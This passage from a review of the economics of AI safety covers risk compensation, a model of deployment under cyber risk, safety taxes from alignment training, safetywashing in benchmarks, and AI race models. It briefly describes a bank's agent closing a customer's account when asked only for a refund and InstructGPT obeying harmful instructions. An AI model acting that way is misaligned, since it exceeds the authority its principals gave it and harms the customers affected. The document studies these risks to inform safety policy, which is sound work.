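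The explanation came after the result. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman and Strong recount that a research assistant was trying to measure the regulation's benefit and couldn't find any. The finding depended on a statistical estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, and it soon drew objections. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) pointed to studies in which belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes.

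Later estimates of risk compensation vary widely. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, found a large response but couldn't estimate it precisely. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests up to then found at least some risk compensation, but those tests relied on aggregate data, which don't follow individual drivers.

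Motor racing provides the closest parallel to a cut in λ. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them. Those changes resemble governance in Choi's model, which limits the damage once an attack has succeeded. But racing drivers are paid to go as fast as they can, so they probably offset more of any safety gain than a commuter or a bank would.

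For ordinary cars, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. If that is right, it seems unlikely that drivers fully offset the technology's benefits by taking more risks. But the estimate relies on records of fatal crashes, which can't show how people would have driven in less safe cars. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that this problem affects most of the field. Police records leave out crashes that didn't happen, and controlled experiments remove the danger drivers would respond to. Aggregate data avoid both problems but can answer only a few questions.

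The research on cars therefore gives good reason to expect some risk compensation, but no reliable estimate of its size for AI. The response could well be larger at a firm than on the road, because a bank with better controls can extend an agent from one department to all of them, while a driver with better brakes can go only somewhat faster. Data on breaches also share a weakness with police records, because a survey of breached firms leaves out the attacks that good controls stopped.

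*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more extreme version of this argument, comparing safety measures to chalk that helps a climber get higher before she falls. If an AI system is sure to fail eventually, and does more harm the more powerful it is, then a safety measure that only delays the failure makes the outcome worse. The conclusion follows, but the assumptions are strong. In Choi's model, by contrast, governance reduces the damage from each unit of AI, and the firm stops expanding when further use is no longer worthwhile.

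### What the result rests on

The paradox depends on assuming that more capable AI comes with wider access. Choi tests this by replacing θ in the damage term with θ^γ, where γ measures how strongly access grows with capability. If γ is 0, a better model needs no more access than a worse one. The paradox then disappears with λ = 2, as deployment rises from 1.17 to 2.17 to 4.17 when θ goes from 1 to 2 to 4.

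Governance and capability are still complements in that case, since the same improvement in governance is worth 2.4 to a firm with θ = 1 and 6.4 to a firm with θ = 4. But the expected loss at θ = 4 no longer rises, and instead falls from 5.90 to 2.75. So complementarity, unlike the paradox, doesn't depend on the assumption that better AI must have wider access.

Choi also holds governance fixed while the firm chooses its deployment and security spending. This is reasonable over a year or so, because a bank can hire more people to watch alerts much faster than it can rebuild its databases. In an extension, the firm can pay to reduce λ, and each reduction costs more than the last. If the work is expensive enough, the firm's best choice is to leave part of the gap open, which Choi calls rational security debt.

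The paper's industry comparison is illustrative, because no existing dataset records how much authority firms give AI as it becomes more capable. Choi instead bases λ on each industry's average data breach cost in IBM's 2024 survey, with λ = 1 at the global average of $4.88 million. This gives a λ of 0.71 for retail, 1.14 for industrial firms, 1.25 for finance and 2.00 for healthcare. With θ and μ both at 2, deployment ranges from 2.62 in retail to 1.00 in healthcare, compared with 4.00 without cyber risk. Retail and industrial firms would accept an upgrade from θ = 0.5 to θ = 2, while finance and healthcare firms would refuse it.

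These labels depend heavily on the scaling. Because λ = 1 is both the global average and the level above which the paradox can occur, every industry with above-average breach costs is exposed to it by construction. The thresholds change with the scale, as Choi acknowledges, and also with the data. IBM (2026) puts the average healthcare breach at $6.64 million and the global average at $4.99 million, which would give healthcare a λ of 1.33. At θ = 2, a healthcare firm's predicted deployment would then be 1.74 instead of 1.00, although the firm would still refuse the upgrade.

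Breach costs are also a poor measure of governance, since they partly reflect how sensitive an industry's records are and how heavily it is regulated. Finance has costly breaches, yet the share of its firms that use AI is above average in the Census Bureau's survey, so breach costs alone can't predict which industries will use the most AI. This doesn't refute Choi, because banks may have higher readiness and the paradox concerns how deployment changes as AI improves.

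The main mechanism still holds in Choi's other checks. Firms that are more ready for AI deploy more of it at every level of capability, but the turning point doesn't move unless the changes that make a firm ready also expose it to more damage. If the value of AI grows faster with capability, the paradox holds over a narrower range. The paradox can become stronger if the probability of a successful attack grows more than in proportion to deployment, perhaps because attackers can pick the weakest of many entry points. Choi shows this last result only for small changes around the firm's best choice.

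Choi's model also leaves out how AI can help defenders. IBM reports that breaches cost $1.93 million less at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security than at those that used none. The extensive users may have had better security to begin with, but if even part of the saving comes from the AI, greater capability could lower λ while raising the value of deployment. Attackers can use better AI too, and the attackers in Choi's model don't adapt to the firm's choices. The model also leaves out rival firms, whose adoption of a new AI model might push the firm into an upgrade it would otherwise refuse.

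Finally, the firm in the model chooses a single level of deployment for all its AI. A real bank could buy a stronger AI system and use it only to read accounts and draft replies, while still using a weaker, better-tested one to move money. Choi expects firms with weak governance to shift towards such low-authority uses as AI improves.

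## Which safety practices pay for the firm itself

In the example so far, the bank pays for every mistake its agent makes, so it has good reason to buy tests, logs and access limits. Many other safety practices mostly prevent losses to other people. Suppose the bank also screens loan applications with AI, which wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic group than from others. Those applicants don't get loans, and the bank may not know that it has lost some good customers. A test for bias would help the applicants far more than the bank.

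Safety practices therefore don't all relate to capability adoption in the same way. Much depends on the private share of harm, which is the part of the damage from an AI failure that the firm itself pays for.

### Who gains from each practice

Reliability tests, logs and access limits mostly save the bank's own money, and the bank gains more from them as it gives the AI agent more work.

A developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon pays for the test and may have to delay a release, but nearly all the people it protects are strangers. The developer does gain something, because a disaster would bring lawsuits and ruin its reputation. But it can't lose more than the company is worth, and the harm could be far larger.

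The table sorts eight practices by who gains. The entries are judgements based on the theory so far, and the times are rough.

| Practice | Benefit to the firm | Benefit to outsiders | Cost in time | Expected relation to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability testing | Large: fewer errors to pay for | Some, mostly to customers | Days or weeks before release | Complement |
| Logging and alerts | Large: staff catch errors early | Some | Little once built | Complement |
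| Access limits | Large: smaller losses from a break-in | Some, if the system holds their data | Moderate, mostly at the start | Complement |
| Privacy protection | Moderate: fewer fines and lost customers | Large | Little for basic steps | Complement where fines are likely |
| Human check of every action | Moderate | Some | Heavy and continual | Substitute |
| Bias testing | Small unless someone complains or sues | Large | Weeks | Little interaction |
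| Misuse testing | Small for most deployers, larger for developers | Large | Weeks | Substitute if it delays release |
| Tests for catastrophic capability | Small compared with the possible harm | Very large | Weeks or months | Substitute if it delays release |

The same control can be a complement at one firm and a substitute at another because the firms pay for different shares of the harm. Suppose each unit of a control prevents £1 of harm per unit of AI but slows the AI enough to cost the firm 30p. If the firm pays for all the harm, each unit of the control makes each unit of AI worth 70p more to the firm, so c, the interaction between AI and safety, is 0.7. If the firm pays for 40% of the harm, c is 0.1. If it pays for 20%, c is −0.1 and the control is a substitute, although it still prevents £1 of harm for every 30p it costs.

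Tests for weapons knowledge are probably the clearest case of this gap between the benefit to society and the benefit to the firm. They protect more people as models learn more, so for society they complement capability. For the developer, their only effect may be a longer delay in releasing a more valuable product.

### A firm that pays for part of the harm

Choi's breach model can show how much the firm's own share of the loss from a breach matters. The table again uses the firm with weak governance (μ = 2 and λ = 2), but λ now covers the whole loss, including losses to outsiders. A firm that pays for 40% of that loss acts as if λ were 0.8. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real firm.

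| | Pays for all harm, θ = 1 | Pays for 40%, θ = 1 | Pays for all harm, θ = 2 | Pays for 40%, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1.17 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 2.47 |
| Security spending | 0.49 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Firm's profit | 0.69 | 2.42 | 0.50 | 3.05 |
| Total expected harm | 1.66 | 4.40 | 2.00 | 7.81 |
| Harm to outsiders | 0 | 2.64 | 0 | 4.69 |

With the weaker AI (θ = 1), the firm that pays for 40% of the harm deploys nearly twice as much AI as the firm that pays for all of it. It also spends nothing on security, because the first pound spent would prevent £2 of harm but save the firm only 80p. Outsiders lose 2.64, more than the firm's profit of 2.42, so everyone together would be better off if the firm used no AI.

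If the firm paid for a somewhat larger share of the harm, its behaviour would change only a little. It spends nothing on security until it pays for more than half the harm. At 60%, it spends 0.17 on security and deploys 1.81, and total harm is still 3.30.

When the AI improves to θ = 2, the firm that pays for all the harm reduces deployment (the deployment paradox), but the firm that pays for 40% of the harm expands deployment and starts spending on security. In a survey, the second firm would correctly be recorded as adopting capability and safety together, even though total harm rises from 4.40 to 7.81. Joint adoption is therefore weak evidence that outsiders are safe.

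Nobody seems to have measured the private share for AI failures, meaning the share of the total loss that falls on the firm itself. In industry examples, Choi assumes that outsiders' losses range from 0.3 times the firm's own in retail to 1.5 times in healthcare, which implies private shares of about 77% and 40%.

### Training that also improves the product

Some practices protect outsiders and also improve the product, so a firm will pay for them even if it receives little of the safety benefit itself. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer.

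OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, which often ignored instructions, into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the first model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

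People preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. The final training stage took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to adopt it.

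The training also made the model worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, or a safety tax when the training is specifically for safety. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, and warned that developers might not adopt techniques with a high tax.

But the training mainly taught the model to do what the customer asked. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The product sold because it followed instructions, which doesn't protect third parties from a customer who asks for something harmful.

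Anthropic also trained models for harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether this would compromise capability and answered with an "almost-categorical no" for large models. Small models performed much worse after the training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples and did about the same on tests with them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reported a similar pattern when researchers only added a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, although models of every size did slightly worse on one language test.

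This "alignment bonus" is relative to a raw model that few customers would want. A developer deciding whether to add harmlessness training would compare the result with a model trained only to be helpful, and helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a scoring model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both reduced the conflict, especially in larger models.

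Safety training again reduced capability in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a model whose reasoning training had raised its average accuracy on mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but had also raised its rate of harmful answers to harmful questions from 16.7% to 60.4%. Training it on 1,000 refusals with long explanations cut harmful answers to 30.8% and accuracy to 56.3%. Training it on short, direct refusals instead cut harmful answers to 0.8% but accuracy to 32.5%, which was lower than before the reasoning training.

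Much of this loss came from the training method. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the safety examples were too unlike the model's own writing, so they had the model rewrite them in its own words before training. When the examples were short refusals, training on the originals cut a smaller model's accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten versions cut it only to 48.7%. The share of safe answers was 99.5% with the originals and 96.3% with the rewritten versions. With another set of examples, though, rewriting recovered only about 3 percentage points of accuracy.

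Part of the measured tax may reflect formatting errors rather than lost ability. *SafeGRPO* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes some of the performance drop after ordinary safety training to models no longer giving answers in the required format. The paper's own reinforcement learning method slightly improved general performance.

Papers from late 2025 still described some loss of capability from safety training, but they differed on its size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the loss slight after the best corrections, while *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) calls it significant despite many attempts to remove it.

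The newest method removes the tax in tests on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the tax as the fall in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't fall. At each step, they calculate one change that would make the model safer and another that would make it reason better. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. A severe conflict would leave little of the safety change, so they also choose the reasoning examples that conflict with it least.

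*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test AI models, argues that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a trade-off, and the evidence now favours that view. The less safety training reduces a model's usefulness, the closer it comes to being a complement to capability adoption. But lost accuracy is only part of the burden. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the difficulty of adding a technique to a developer's existing training process, and the method of Sun and colleagues needs extra reasoning data and a second model to grade answers. A developer that bears only a small share of the harm itself may still find that too much trouble.

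### Safety scores that rise with capability

If more capable models are also safer, a developer can improve its safety scores without spending anything on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They combined a dozen tests of general skills, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

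Scores on about half the benchmarks closely tracked capability. In the table, a higher safety score is always better, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers people like | 0.79 |
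| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to get round its refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Their results also fit the division between practices that benefit customers and those that benefit other people. Customers will pay for accurate, well-liked answers, which improve as developers build more capable models. Resistance to jailbreaks and a lack of knowledge about weapons mostly protect other people, and neither improved with capability. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it harms users but may also please them.

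A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If it measures a real safety property, more capable models are safer in that respect, and researchers can turn to problems that scale won't solve. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. With only 26 models, a correlation of 0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The correlation also depends on how a benchmark scores answers. Two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 on the same questions, because the first also rewards accuracy.

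Later criticism concerns AI agents, which few benchmarks in 2024 covered. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an agent must do the task, resist attackers and stay within the authority it was given, and that tests which only record whether it refuses or complies don't check whether it stays within that authority. A bank's agent could reject every fraudulent email in such a test and still close a customer's account when asked only for a refund. The paper also points to a case in which training against attacks made an agent less safe. The bank therefore has a reason to test the agent on the bank's own tasks, whatever score the supplier reports.

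### What product managers choose to do

Product managers, who coordinate the building and release of a product, see these costs directly. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. The survey asked which responsible AI practices people had adopted in their work with generative AI, which produces text, images or code:

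- Protecting data privacy: 46.9%
- Taking training in responsible AI: 42.6%
- Asking about a model's data or limitations: 38.3%
- Documenting data or models, or similar steps towards transparency: 30.7%
- Using methods that help explain a model's output: 30.4%
- Testing for bias: 30.0%
- Auditing AI tools: 25.4%
- Attacking the system on purpose to find weaknesses, known as red teaming: 14.2%
- None of these: 19.8%

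In the interviews, managers favoured practices one person could carry out without slowing development or asking senior managers for approval, such as checking whether an output made sense or keeping private data out of a chatbot. Audits and red teaming need specialists, money and time. One manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so someone who stopped a release could miss out on a promotion.

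How much a practice delays a release seems to explain its rank better than who benefits from it. Privacy protection, which helps outsiders a great deal, was the most common practice, and bias testing, which mostly helps outsiders, was slightly more common than auditing. Training came second even though Smith and colleagues class it as a high-resource practice, perhaps because a course needn't delay a release. The figure for red teaming may also be low because the sample included people who only used AI tools at work and had no AI product to attack. All the answers are self-reported, and Google funded the research.

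Company policy had the strongest link with red teaming. Smith and colleagues report that a policy on generative AI made red teaming 14 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood. If 5% of people without a policy did red teaming, the same ratio would imply that about 43% of people with one did, roughly nine times the share. The policy may not have caused even that gap, since a firm that already planned to test its systems would have had more reason to write one.

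## How competition, deadlines and tight budgets squeeze safety out

A safety practice that delays a release hurts a firm more when a rival might release first. Most formal models of AI races start from this problem. But firms also cut safety for reasons that have little to do with rivals, such as bonuses for meeting launch dates or a shortage of cash.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so more precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures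 enmity. If e is 1, a team sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose the teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

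s = μ/(en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Adding rivals lowers safety because each team is less likely to win and suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
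| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes large risks whenever the second team is close. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. Adding teams can then make disaster less likely, because a weak team is less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

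The result about knowledge depends on the assumption that the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also lets luck affect who wins. Rivals who learn that they are close still cut corners on safety, but rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge therefore tends to make the race safer, unless small leads are very likely to decide it.

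Economists also disagree about how the number of rivals affects safety. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which the most reckless firm alone determines the risk of a catastrophe that hurts everyone. A firm more careful than its rivals would lower its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the firms end up equally reckless. Polborn finds that two rivals are the worst case, because with more of them, taking slightly more risk is less likely to decide who wins. Under Polborn's formula, this holds only if a firm would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. Since a company's own loss is limited, a large enough prize could reverse the result.

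Polborn later reached the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In the model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources to divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

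*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the motives for racing in a model where three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. At full speed, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. These numbers come from a scenario, not from data.

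In this model, a month's delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by 2.75%. Of that, 0.25% comes from waiting longer for the money and 2.5% from the lower chance of beating rivals to a commercial prize. If a common rule slowed all three labs, none would lose ground, so a month's delay would reduce each lab's payoff by only 0.25% and remove three times as much danger. A lab acting alone will therefore accept a month's delay only if it is 33 times as useful as it would need to be under the common rule. Under that rule, the labs would delay for 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

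Gan finds that the contest for the prize explains 91% of the difference in risk if we remove the contest first, but only 39% if we first make each lab count all the danger its own research creates. The effects of the two motives multiply, so neither figure is the true share. More rivals again raise the risk, from a 53% chance of catastrophe with two labs to 81% with four. Labs also speed up when safety research improves, which cancels some of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% at the new one.

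In most of these models, firms choose once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low, keep pace with safety knowledge if it is high, and may do either in between. A firm that breaks away leads only until its rival catches up, and meanwhile it exposes both firms to the risk of disaster.

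Restraint is easier to sustain when safety knowledge advances faster or firms care more about future profits. It is harder when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Although knowledge about rivals can make a single contest more dangerous, it can make a long race safer because each firm can make its own restraint depend on what the other does.

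Laboratory evidence fits part of this theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and their choices also depended on their opponent's previous move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of such a game. Unsafe development moves a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earns 1.4 more points in every round, whatever the rival does, but it exposes that player alone to a growing risk of a setback. The game therefore shows how people race when they bear their own risks, but not how they treat a catastrophe that would hurt everyone.

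### When competition rewards safety

Competition has nearly the opposite effect in Tsoy's model of firms that rent AI from one supplier. Safety training lowers a firm's accident costs, so the firm can expand at its rivals' expense. The industry gains nothing when customers merely change firms, so competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. With five firms and moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), if only one firm cuts its costs, it gains 2.3 times as much as it would if all five did.

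More rivals also leave each firm with fewer sales and therefore fewer accidents, so preventing them saves it less money. In the same example, going from two firms to five reduces a firm's gain from a small cut in costs by about a third. The supplier may also invest too little in safety training, because it bargains with the firms over fees and receives only part of what the training is worth to them.

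Tsoy and the race models can both be right because they describe different conditions. The firms Tsoy describes pay for their own accidents, and safety training doesn't delay their products. In a race, safety work takes time and much of the benefit goes to others. Stronger competition could therefore lead a bank to test its agent's reliability more thoroughly, but lead an AI developer to shorten its tests for weapons knowledge.

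### When computing power gets cheaper

The price of computing power affects both activities at once. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study rival developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). Performance p and safety s are

p = B·Xp^β and s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The parameter β measures how quickly performance improves with computing power, α measures how quickly safety does, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets more powerful. A and B are constants.

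If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, it multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1, the odds fall to about 7.6 to 1 when θ = 1.5 and rise to about 10.7 to 1 when θ = 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, which does not prove that it holds in general.

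When θ is high, a developer can respond to cheaper computing by spending more on safety and still become less safe, because its system has become harder to control. But customers can keep θ low or even make it negative. Jensen and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car unless it is both capable and safe. They distinguish this from decisions about what the car may do. Letting it drive itself in cities as well as on motorways makes the same level of safety more expensive.

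A small subsidy to one developer may harm safety by intensifying the race, but a very large one can help by leaving rivals practically unable to compete, so that the developer can afford to spend heavily on safety.

### Bonuses for launching

Even a firm with no close rivals may reward its staff in ways that discourage safety work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewarding the parts of a job that managers can measure can draw effort away from the parts they can't. Teachers paid according to test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, and factory workers paid by the piece may abuse the machines they share.

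The model's key assumption is that a worker's costs depend on total effort, so each task makes the others more burdensome. Here is a simplified version for a product team that divides its effort between launch work L and safety work S. Managers can see whether the team meets its launch dates, so they pay a bonus of b per unit of launch work. They can't measure safety work, but the team cares about it anyway, valuing the first unit at k and each further unit less. The team's payoff is

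bL + kS − S²/2 − (L + S)²/2,

where the last term is the cost of effort. The team does best with

L = 2b − k and S = k − b,

as long as neither is negative. Any increase in the bonus therefore reduces safety work by the same amount. If k is 6, a bonus of 4 leads to 2 units of each kind of work. A bonus of 5 leads to 4 units of launch work and 1 of safety work, and a bonus of 6 leads to 6 units of launch work and no safety work at all.

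Large launch bonuses can reduce safety work even when launch work and safety work are complements for the firm. Suppose revenue is L × S, where L is launch work and S is safety work, so neither is worth anything without the other. Revenue is 4 with a launch bonus of 4, rises to 4.5 with a bonus of 4.5, and falls to 0 with a bonus of 6. Too large a bonus loses the firm revenue, even though each manager who raises it sees more launch work as a result.

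Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a firm may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it can measure some of the output well. Another remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI company could employ a separate red team on fixed salaries. This would protect the testers' time, but it wouldn't help much if the product team could ignore their findings.

Paying employees directly for safety works only if safety is measured well. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to state tests to improve her performance rating. A team paid a bonus for its score on a safety benchmark might likewise raise the score without making the product safer.

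### Short horizons and scarce cash

In the earlier example, the bank could save £2 million now by dismissing the people who investigate alerts, but it would lose £5 million later. If all the losses came next year, the bank would prefer the cut only if its discount rate were above 150%, so a patient bank with access to credit would keep the investigators.

A firm that can't borrow has to compare the loss from the cut with what the cash could earn elsewhere. The cut costs £2.50 next year for each pound it saves today, so saving £2 million costs £5 million. A start-up that could use the £2 million to finish a product that earns £6 million next year would gain by making the same cut. A firm close to failure has another reason to make the cut, because it may not survive to pay for the losses. At an interest rate of 10%, the cut pays if the firm has less than a 44% chance of surviving the year.

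Much less pressure is enough to make firms cut safety practices that mainly protect outsiders. If the bank paid for only 40% of the later losses, cutting the practice would save it £2 million now and cost it £2 million next year. Even a bank with plenty of cash would then make the cut.

Short horizons also make races worse. Impatience is a minor motive in Gan's model because the labs discount the future at only 3% a year. A start-up short of cash might well discount it at 30% a year. Each month of delay would then reduce the prize's expected value to the lab by 2.5% through discounting, as much as it does by lowering the lab's chance of winning.

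Customers and insurers can make a firm lose money sooner for cutting safety. If banks won't buy an agent without seeing test results, a start-up that skips the tests loses sales this year. If an insurer would charge the bank £2.5 million more after it dismissed its investigators, the cut would save nothing. But the insurer has to be able to check the bank's controls. If it charges the same price regardless, the bank has less reason to be careful, because the insurer covers its losses. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the same problem with fire insurance, which leaves homeowners with too little reason to prevent fires.

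Reputation works in a similar way. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), firms share a market in proportion to their speed, but a firm that ignores safety loses all its sales if people find out. Suppose ignoring safety makes a firm 1.5 times as fast as its one careful rival, raising its market share from 50% to 60% unless it is exposed. Leaving aside the cost of accidents, cutting safety is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below about 17%. Reputation should therefore protect practices whose absence customers would soon notice, but do little to protect tests for rare disasters. It also matters less to a firm that expects to fail anyway.

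### Who cuts, when, and what goes first

The table sets out what each mechanism predicts.

| Cause | Who cuts | When | What goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Firms with close rivals | When a rival is about to release, or has just done so | Practices that delay a release |
| Cheaper computing, if θ is high | All developers | After prices fall | Safety relative to capability, even if budgets rise |
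| Launch bonuses | Teams with strong bonuses, even without close rivals | Before launch dates and pay reviews | Practices that managers don't measure |
| Scarce cash | Firms that can't borrow or may fail | Before a funding round or a loan repayment | Practices that cost cash now and prevent later losses |

The theory of racing doesn't settle whether leaders or laggards cut safety more. Participants who fell behind in the experiment took more risks. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, finds that a laggard may hold back from using a risky technology until it has caught up, if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable. Comparing the same firm before and after a rival's release is therefore a better test than comparing leaders with laggards.

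A firm might drop red teaming because it delays a release, costs cash or is hard to measure. When a firm drops a practice with only one of these features, the reason is easier to identify. If a firm has already paid for two weeks of automated tests before each release, skipping them saves time but no cash, so a firm in a race has a reason to skip them but a firm short of cash doesn't. Staff who investigate alerts after launch cost cash but delay nothing, so a firm would cut them to save money, not time. Clear notes on a model's known weaknesses take little time or cash, but their quality is hard to measure. If a team stops writing them after its launch bonus rises, the bonus is the likely cause.

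A firm's behavior after the pressure lifts can also help show why it cut safety. A firm that lacked cash should restore safety work after raising money, while a firm racing its rivals may spend the new money on moving faster. If launch bonuses were the cause, safety work should recover when managers change the bonuses, even if the firm has no additional cash and its rivals are as close as before.

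## How to test whether two practices are complements

Suppose a survey of 1,000 firms finds that 40% of the firms using AI carry out formal risk assessments, compared with 16% of those that don't. We can't conclude from this that each practice makes the other more valuable, because the invented survey below gives the same percentages even though neither practice has any effect on the other.

| | Firms | AI users | AI users that assess risks | Non-users that assess risks |
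|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200 | 120 | 84 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Small | 800 | 120 | 12 (10%) | 68 of 680 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | 96 (40%) | 124 of 760 (16%) |

A fifth of these firms are large. Among large firms, 60% use AI and 70% assess risks, while among small firms the shares are 15% and 10%. Within each size group, AI users are exactly as likely to assess risks as non-users. The gap in the bottom row appears because half the AI users are large firms, compared with about a tenth of the non-users.

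Economists have three main ways to improve on raw percentages. They can compare adoption among similar firms, compare the profits of firms with different combinations of practices, or find an outside influence that changes adoption of one practice and see whether adoption of the other changes with it.

### Comparing similar firms

Dividing the survey by firm size is enough to remove the false result here. When there are more traits to consider, a researcher can predict each firm's AI use and risk assessment from traits such as size, industry and age. If the two are complements, firms that use more AI than predicted should also tend to assess risks more than predicted.

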